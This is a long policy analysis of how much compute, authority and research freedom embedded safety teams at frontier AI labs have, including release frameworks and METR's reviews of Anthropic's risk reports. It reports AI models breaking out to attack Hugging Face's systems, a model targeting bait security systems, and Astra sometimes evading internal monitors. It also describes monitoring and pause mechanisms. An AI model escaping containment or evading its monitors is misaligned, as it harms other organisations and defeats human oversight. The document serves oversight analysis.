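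Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²². If an H100 chip does 1 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second on this kind of work, the project would need about 44,000 to 175,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices Denain and Wu used, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, that would cost $65,000 to $525,000.

Storage may have been just as expensive. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. At $20 per terabyte a month, a cloud customer would pay about $450,000 a month to store them, though Google presumably pays much less.

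Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as before, and trained over a trillion parameters. These figures aren't enough to estimate the compute because they leave out how much text the team used for training. At the same storage price, storing the data alone would cost an outside group $2.2 million a month.

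CIFAR gives each project it funds up to $165,000 a year, and AI Forge's awards are about $1.5 million. A CIFAR project could afford the chips for the original Gemma Scope only if their cost was at the low end of the estimate, and they would still take about 40 percent of its money. A university group with one server of eight H100s has about 70,000 chip-hours a year, so the same work would occupy the whole server for between seven months and two and a half years. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.58 million H100s at the end of 2025, which together could do the work in less than seven minutes.

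Once Google DeepMind has published the tools, nobody else has to pay to train them. So some of the compute that embedded teams use also helps outside research, although no tally of grants includes it.

Other projects are far cheaper. Anthropic's agents used about $18,000 of compute in their 800 hours, or $22.50 an hour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of part of a model from that part's input. The compute it lists adds up to roughly 900 to 1,000 hours on H200 chips. The table compares these projects with the two other small studies, using the same rental prices for data-centre chips and assuming 25 cents an hour for consumer graphics cards.

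| Project | Stated resources | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute | $65,000–525,000, plus storage |
| Anthropic's supervision project | 800 agent-hours | $18,000 |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | 900–1,000 H200-hours, plus at least 50,000 calls to Claude | $1,300–3,100, without the calls |
| *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* | 180–220 A100-hours, plus $300 of Claude use | $570–960 |
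| *Beyond a Bag of Features* | Four RTX 3090 cards for about 17 days | $400 |

Nearly any funded group could afford the last three, and a CIFAR project could afford Anthropic's several times over. The costs all exclude salaries, and some may also exclude failed attempts.

A list of finished projects doesn't show that outside researchers have all the compute they need, because people choose projects that fit the compute they have, and the list leaves out those they never started. *Gemma Scope* makes this point about sparse autoencoders, whose cost was "limiting the ambition of interpretability research".

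The small projects also account for very little of the compute that embedded teams use. Anthropic's safety work, at about 6 percent of its research compute, probably used an average of $13–19 million of compute a week in the second quarter of 2026. One week of that would pay for at least 700 projects the size of the supervision experiment. Most of the compute probably goes to larger experiments or to running large models many times, and Anthropic hasn't published what each of those costs.

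### AI agents as research labour

AI agents can write code, run experiments and read the results, so they work partly as extra staff. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The daily median had roughly quadrupled since mid-August, when it was just over $600. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

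The figure covers all of OpenAI's researchers, not just safety staff. OpenAI's September report defined a researcher as any member of its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Safety researchers might use agents more or less than the median. The figure is also based on the prices outside customers pay, which are probably higher than OpenAI's own costs. If serving customers cost 60 percent of revenue, as it reportedly did at Anthropic in 2025, $600,000 of use would cost OpenAI about $360,000.

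Outside groups often pay list price. At $2,400 a day, one researcher would use up a full CIFAR grant in 69 working days, before the group paid any salaries. A team of 25 people, about the size of OpenAI's former Superalignment team, would need $15 million a year. Outside groups can buy most of the same agents, but few could afford to use them as freely.

Safety groups outside the labs sometimes can't buy the best agent at all. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its release. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with it as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that AI was helping as much as making employees four times faster at everything would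 help.

Other measures also suggest large but uneven gains. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each researcher each day, on average, in October. The agents finished 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, though researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Interviewees still complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

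A lab's safety share may already include some of the value of agents. Agents run on the lab's chips, so a lab that counts its own use of models as research compute has included the agents its safety researchers use. In that case, adding $600,000 per researcher would count them twice.

### How much research a small share of compute allows

Cheap labour is less useful to a team that has no chips for its experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that Greenblatt proposed to describe how the two work together:

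software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Labour includes people and AI agents, and compute runs the experiments. The exponents add to one, so a lab that doubles both inputs doubles its rate of progress. Doubling only labour raises the rate by 46 percent, and doubling only compute raises it by 37 percent.

Suppose a safety team has as much labour as the whole lab but only 6 percent of the compute. Its output would be 0.06^0.45, or about 28 percent, of what the lab could produce with all its labour and compute. If the team also had only 6 percent of the labour, its output would be 6 percent of the lab's.

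| Labour | Compute | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 28% |
| 20% | 6% | 12% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic for a lab like Anthropic, although the 20 percent is only an example. In that case, each safety researcher would produce a little under 60 percent as much as the lab's average researcher. A team with 6 percent of the chips may therefore do more than 6 percent of the research, but it would need a very large staff to reach 28 percent.

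In this model, a larger safety share also reduces the rest of the lab's output only slightly. Raising the share from 6 to 12 percent of research compute would increase the safety team's output by 37 percent if its labour stayed the same. Everyone else would have 88 percent of the compute instead of 94, and their output would fall by about 3 percent.

All this assumes that safety research responds to labour and compute as capabilities research does. Tadepalli's model describes software progress, meaning better AI from better methods, and he doesn't apply it to safety. The exponents for safety could be quite different. In Gan's model, for example, doubling a lab's safety share helps only a little over half as much as it does here. There is also no agreed unit for measuring safety output.

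The result also depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. Tadepalli's formula sets it at one. A more general formula allows other values:

output = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

An elasticity of σ corresponds to ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. For a team with all the labour and 6 percent of the compute, the results are:

| Elasticity | How easily labour replaces compute | Output |
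|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | 6% |
| 0.5 | With difficulty | 12% |
| 1 | As in Tadepalli's formula | 28% |
| 2 | Easily | 44% |
| Unlimited | Perfectly | 58% |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their model, labour and compute replace each other easily, but in the other, which allows for the growing scale of frontier experiments, they hardly do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress depends on experimental compute alone, partly to simplify the mathematics. Under that assumption, hiring more safety researchers or giving them more agents would produce no extra progress without more chips.

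Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the most pessimistic views about such shortages. He still thinks a shortage could slow progress later. Tadepalli replies in effect that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. After allowing for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, while METR had estimated 80 percent. If he is right, the acceleration is weaker evidence that a safety team could use AI agents to make up for a lack of compute.

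### Safety work limited by people or ideas

The supply of chips makes little difference to some safety research. *Beyond a Bag of Features* took 17 days, including a week of preliminary experiments, on four graphics cards of a kind that gamers could buy in 2020. Reading transcripts of suspicious behaviour or deciding what a release test should measure can take even less computing power. Ten times as many chips would hardly speed up such work if the same few people had to do it.

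Other projects are limited by ideas. In Anthropic's supervision experiment, the agents designed every test, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had enough compute to train over a trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2. But by the release, it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" (sparse autoencoders), according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. With more chips, the team could have trained more SAEs, but it would still have had to work out whether they were the right tool.

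AI may ease this shortage of ideas too. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had led a work session off course and asked its models what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the company's researchers. But if models become good at choosing experiments, safety teams will have more ideas worth testing, and a shortage of chips will hold back more of their work.

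## Whether safety teams can stop or change a release

A safety team with plenty of compute for testing can find a serious flaw in a model and still have no say over what the lab does next. Someone else usually decides whether to delay the model, retrain it or release it as planned.

Frontier labs' safety frameworks set out how the labs make release decisions. These company policies list dangerous capabilities and the precautions for each. The labs wrote the policies themselves and can change them. Some laws now address the same issues. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document matching its practices to Californian and EU requirements, but it kept its older framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

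### Who decides at OpenAI

That older policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

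| Who | What they do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | Test the model and report on its capabilities and safeguards | They don't make the decision |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, then recommends release, more tests or stronger safeguards | The chief executive can decide without it |
| Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | Makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk | The board can reverse it |
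| Board, with its Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions, demands reports and can order a different course | It depends largely on management for information |

The Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from across the company. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, whose decision is final within the group. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't delay a release by withholding its opinion. It should also try to recommend measures that disrupt the company's work as little as possible. To stay in the group, a member who keeps recommending delays must therefore be reappointed by the person whose plans the delays affect.

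Only the board can overrule the chief executive, and to do so it has to know that there was a disagreement. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, so an override would be hard to hide from staff who asked about it. Employees can also report a suspected breach of the policy.

At OpenAI, the chief executive has the final word on a release and also decides what resources the framework's safety work gets, including the budget for tests whose results might count against the release.

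A rival's release can also weaken the effect of a safety team's finding. If a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

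Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set required precautions for each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2 of the policy, this officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. At OpenAI, no individual below the chief executive has a formal part in such decisions.

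Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, relies more on disclosure. It has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviewers for those reports, and METR has since reviewed part of one report. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. A critical review may embarrass the company and prompt a change, but it doesn't give the reviewer the power to hold back a model.

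Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as published in 2025, staff test models for "critical capability levels". If a model reaches one, they write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, must find the safety case adequate before general release. On paper this is stronger than a right to advise, because the body can block the release. But the body is part of the company, and the researchers who found the problem may not sit on it.

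### OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026

The best-documented case of a safety concern changing a frontier lab's plans began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described what followed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

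| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restored them in stages |
| The same period | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and paused Astra work that lacked new security controls |
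| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, with its largest planned reinforcement learning run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

The Critical rating did not cause the pause in OpenAI's largest run, because OpenAI did not confirm the rating until four days after that run had restarted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI wrote in its own post that day only that it might. Forlini also reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

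The two weeks cover the wider pause, and the largest run was on hold for longer. OpenAI didn't say when that hold began. It lasted at least ten days, from 18 to 28 August, and more than five weeks if it began around 20 July, when most of the chips running reinforcement learning on Astra were already being used to test safety measures.

OpenAI's three posts don't name anyone who ordered the pause. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained it to reporters and called for ways to coordinate such slowdowns between labs and countries. His public support for the pause doesn't show whether safety staff had to persuade him.

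The finding about Astra did have quick effects. OpenAI tested the model over a few days, reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced restrictions the next day. By 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety and alignment jobs had priority. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

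How much the rule required is open to argument. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The text contains no such standard, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI therefore had to decide what the rule meant when it first used it. In August it wrote stricter controls, stopped the Astra work that didn't meet them and let the rest continue. This was a reasonable way to apply the rule if the new controls counted as the missing standard. But OpenAI had not yet confirmed what Astra could do, so it arguably couldn't know which controls were enough.

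OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement, probably with more protection than it would have had otherwise. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. Sol went after those systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Some of this work had begun long before the summer, so not all of the added protection came from the pause.

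OpenAI also released Astra despite finding it harder to monitor than Sol, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra could better control its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI published these findings and added monitoring to the released product. Someone had accepted the remaining risk, as the framework allows.

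GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of a stopped release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI must have lost something by holding it back, but perhaps less than it would have lost by holding back GPT-6 Astra, because customers already had that model.

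### The power to stop a run

Since the summer, safety staff at OpenAI have had more direct authority over individual training runs than over releases. Automated monitors now check reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

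This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a run. To delay a release, the Safety Advisory Group has to convince the chief executive that the danger is serious enough, but after a monitoring alert, uncertainty alone is enough to stop the run, and nobody has to contact the chief executive first. The research team also gets the alert, though, so safety staff may have to argue with the people whose run they want to pause.

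OpenAI has added a "blocking" test of alignment before its staff can use a new model in the Astra class. The test matters because a model can do damage before release, as the one that attacked Hugging Face did. A blocking test is close to a veto if nobody can waive a failure, but it is much weaker if the executive who wants the model can also lower the passing mark.

These powers are narrow. A monitor can catch a model breaking into another system, but a researcher who thinks the company should not train the next model at all has no similar mechanism and has to take that concern to management.

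### Anthropic's policy change in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause developing and deploying a model if it could not put adequate precautions in place before the model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also wrote that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026)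 added that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

The argument against pausing alone is serious. If several companies are close to the frontier, one of them stopping may delay dangerous AI very little, and the lab that stops loses revenue, influence and access to the newest models for its own safety research. But this was already true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to pause is also meant to withstand competition, since a company without rivals would have little reason to rush past its own precautions.

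Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people outside the company who follow it closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Many now expected it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

The change deprived the company's safety researchers of an argument for stopping, though it didn't reduce their compute. Before it, a team that found the precautions inadequate could cite a written rule that required the company to stop. Afterwards, the team had to persuade management that slowing down was worthwhile this time. The team never fully controlled how the old rule was used, because executives judged whether its conditions applied. Still, an executive who wanted to go ahead would have had to dispute the team's finding or visibly break a promise, and now needs to do neither.

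Anthropic can still choose to wait, and a spokesperson told Axios in November that it may do so even when that costs the company money. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. This is evidence that the company is willing to delay, although the length of that delay is unknown. But the safety team can rely less on management's case-by-case decisions than on a rule.

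### Reorganised teams at OpenAI

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team at about the same time, early in 2026. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company moved the team's seven employees to other groups and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist.

Despite what its name suggests, this team had a different job from the Superalignment team, which ended in 2024. OpenAI created the newer group that same year to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. TechCrunch, quoted by Ftrain, described its job as communicating that mission to the public and to OpenAI's own staff. The team might have influenced how colleagues thought about a release, but it had no part in the process that runs from testing a model to deciding whether to release it. Its closing is therefore some evidence of how OpenAI organises such work, but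 very little evidence of whether safety researchers can stop a model.

Changes at OpenAI in July bear more directly on release decisions. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that OpenAI had merged safety and research under a new vice president. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of the month. That team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's reply, which said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain.

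The two accounts agree that senior staff in separate areas are responsible for the work, but disagree on whether a Preparedness team still exists. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had a full view of the risks, which would matter for a model whose danger comes from a combination of abilities. In a merged department, one manager could also weigh an objection against research deadlines and settle it before it reached the Safety Advisory Group.

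In the first week of August, OpenAI's evaluators found possible Critical capabilities in Astra, and the company restricted work on the model within a day. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of whatever OpenAI had done to the Preparedness team by the end of July.

### What employees told Axios

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. The article, published by Axios on 24 November, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff with direct knowledge of what release would mean said they feared that executives would choose profit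 over safety, and several thought the executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, so the concern is hard to dismiss as the view of a few unhappy people. But the story doesn't show how common the concern is, because Mills gives no figure for the share of staff who agree. Not everyone quoted necessarily works on safety, and worried employees have more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter.

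The report is weaker evidence about staff influence than it first seems. The employees mostly described a fear about a future decision, since the models were still unreleased and no executive had yet overruled staff by releasing them. The delay could mean that executives were listening to safety researchers, that they had reached the same view by themselves, or that the models weren't ready for other reasons.

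But their fear is evidence of how much they trusted the existing process. People inside the companies can see how managers handled earlier findings, and many of those who spoke to Mills did not expect the process to protect a safety objection when a lot of money was at stake. If they had held a veto, or known of a colleague who did, they would have had less to fear.

The report also shows why authority over releases isn't enough. One idea under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack, which unreleased models carried out, supports this. The power to block every release would not give a safety team control over training runs or the agents its colleagues use each day.

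### Influence without a veto

People who favour integrated safety teams argue that a veto comes too late to be much use. By the time a lab considers a release, it has already chosen the training data, decided which behaviour to reward and spent most of the money. Safety researchers who work with the people training the model can change these choices. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to work at many stages, from the data used in its first phase of training to the grading of its answers during reinforcement learning. A team that could only approve or block the release would not have produced that improvement.

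The improvements in Astra are good evidence that such influence exists, even though OpenAI designed and ran the tests. They are weaker evidence of how strong it is. Customers also want an agent that respects its limits and doesn't break into other systems, so safety researchers didn't have to overcome the company's commercial interest to get this work done.

The opposing view is that influence without a veto lasts only until safety and business seriously conflict. Anthropic's policy change supports this most directly, because a company known for caution withdrew its promise to pause and cited competition as a reason. The refusals of the Superalignment team's requests for compute also support it. In both cases, executives decided how much the company would give up for safety.

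OpenAI's slowdown is the main evidence against this view. The company paused training on its most important new models, at what it called great cost, and later kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. But the July attack had harmed other companies and become public, so continuing as before would also have hurt OpenAI. A harder test would be whether the company held back a model it badly needed to sell because of a danger only the safety team had seen.

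Outsiders rarely learn how labs do on that test, and the cases they hear about are not a fair sample. Suppose a lab's executives receive 20 serious warnings and act on half of them. The company announces eight of the ten it acted on, and reporters find out about two of the ten it ignored. The public would then know of ten warnings and think executives had acted on 80 percent of them. If the company kept quiet about the warnings it acted on and more of the ignored ones leaked, the same executives would look much worse.

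A veto can cause problems because safety researchers can be wrong, and false alarms would delay useful models and frustrate their colleagues. A veto that management can withdraw is also least reliable in the disputes management cares about most. A chief executive who appoints the person with the veto may find it easier to replace that person than to compromise. A company can also drop a rule that becomes too burdensome, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

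A more durable arrangement might let the safety team delay a release but leave the final decision to someone else. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works like this for training runs. For a release, an objection from the team could stop the launch until the board had read the team's finding and the chief executive's written reasons for going ahead. The board could still approve the release, but the team would not need the chief executive's help to reach the board. Since November 2026, OpenAI has also had outside assessors examining its models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a process for resolving disputes, so the company has already accepted the need for one when outsiders disagree with it about safety.

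## How free embedded researchers are to choose topics and publish

A safety researcher with plenty of compute may still need a manager's approval to start a project and a reviewer's approval to publish it. An employer can also influence research through confidentiality rules, employees' shares in the company, and decisions to dismiss or reassign people. University researchers face some of these pressures too, but their employer usually doesn't sell the product they are testing.

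### Choosing what to study

Most of the evidence on how freely embedded researchers can choose topics concerns whole teams. When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, the company's leaders didn't have to forbid the team's more theoretical work, because the people doing it now had other jobs.

A change of topic can also reflect good scientific judgment. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after spending a lot of compute on them, and may have found better questions. Outsiders usually can't tell whether researchers or their managers lost interest in a topic.

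Labs don't publish lists of the safety projects that staff proposed and managers rejected. The closest evidence is OpenAI's refusal of requests for extra compute, but this doesn't show that managers disliked the topics.

Hiring could also narrow the range of topics researchers choose, even if they feel entirely free to choose them. People tend to join a lab whose research plans they already like, and someone who thinks the company should stop training frontier models may never apply.

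### Review before publication

Labs review research before it leaves the company, and they have some good reasons to. A paper might explain how to get past a safeguard, help someone make a weapon, or give a rival a useful training method. But the same review lets a company delay or soften a paper whose only harm would be to embarrass it.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, cited limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving in October 2024. He wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. His complaint is more credible because he had helped write OpenAI's publication policies and considered some restrictions reasonable for a company.

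The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that managers at Google DeepMind had tightened the review of papers and introduced a six-month delay for some research on generative AI. One anonymous employee made two fairly specific claims to the newspaper. The employee said the company had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, and had blocked another on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses.

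No frontier lab appears to publish how many safety papers its reviewers approve, change, delay or reject, though labs could easily collect these numbers and publish them without revealing trade secrets.

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about training and compute, is commercially sensitive. A safety researcher there would therefore probably need permission to publish a full account of their team's share of the company's compute.

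### Shares, exit terms and dismissal

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign and expected to give up shares worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

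OpenAI changed the terms within days of the Vox article. It said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, removed the clause from its exit papers and released former staff from the promise unless it had been mutual. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had put similar clauses in some severance agreements and said it was removing them. These terms can help explain why some people who left before then kept quiet, but not why someone who left OpenAI in 2026 would. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply to company secrets.

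California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees working on catastrophic risks who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. The law does not give these employees a right to publish their research or talk to a journalist about it.

Labs generally pay staff partly in shares, which gives safety researchers a stake in the company's success. Anthropic treats such a stake as a problem for outside evaluators. It wants evaluators who neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally, a standard few of its own employees could meet.

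Nobody seems to have measured whether owning shares in a lab changes what its safety researchers study or conclude. A rough example suggests that fear of losing the job matters more than the share price. A researcher might have $2 million in vested shares and another $2 million that will vest only if they stay. A finding that cut the company's value by 1 percent would cost them $40,000, but dismissal would cost them the unvested $2 million. Vested shares that can be sold may even make researchers freer to speak, because they can afford to leave.

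Documented dismissals of safety researchers are few and disputed. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had asked outside researchers for comments on a document about preparing for advanced AI, after removing sensitive material. He also said the company had earlier warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising concerns. His case can't show that labs punish unwelcome research, but colleagues who heard his version might well have become more careful.

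Reassignment is better documented, since OpenAI has openly moved the members of several teams. But it is harder to interpret, because companies reorganise for many reasons and the researchers keep their pay.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When a lab keeps evidence private, outsiders have to rely on the lab's own account of the risks. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has checked several of Anthropic's accounts against material the public could not see.

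Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. Its longest argument is about misalignment. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. The company concludes from these and several other claims that the risk of catastrophe is low.

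Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

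If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, it will rise as they improve unless alignment and safeguards improve too. Embedded safety teams are supposed to provide those improvements. METR's judgment that the risk is low therefore gives little support to the idea that the compute Anthropic uses for safety had already made its models safe.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed description of a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it. But people who read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring.

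In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They learned about the weaker monitoring only because Anthropic's staff had written the examples down. The staff deserve credit for that, but METR would not have found problems that the staff had missed or left out.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after the company's comments but didn't alter any conclusions. Even so, reviewers who know a company can veto their work may write more cautiously from the start.

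METR's other reviews of Anthropic follow a similar pattern.

| Published | Subject | Did METR agree with the conclusion? | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, very low risk | Several of the supporting claims were weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February risk report | Yes, very low risk | The evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August risk report | Yes, as a best guess | Far from enough evidence to rule out misalignment |
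| November 2026 | Automated research, August risk report | Yes, low risk | Models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

For the March review, METR (2026) saw passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests of the model, suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields.

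METR had much more private data for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the July models might already have been capable enough to trigger a warning Anthropic had defined for itself.

METR's repeated agreement is some evidence that the lab's conclusions were right, because METR could often check them in other ways. But each time, the lab's argument did not fully support its conclusion. If a future conclusion were wrong, the lab's report might look much the same, and only a reviewer with separate evidence would notice the error.

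### More access, more redactions

In October, Anthropic gave a team of six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company can't veto the team's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

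These descriptions are compatible, since a company can let evaluators publish a verdict but remove the reasons for it. Something close to that happened with METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment was heavily redacted, but METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

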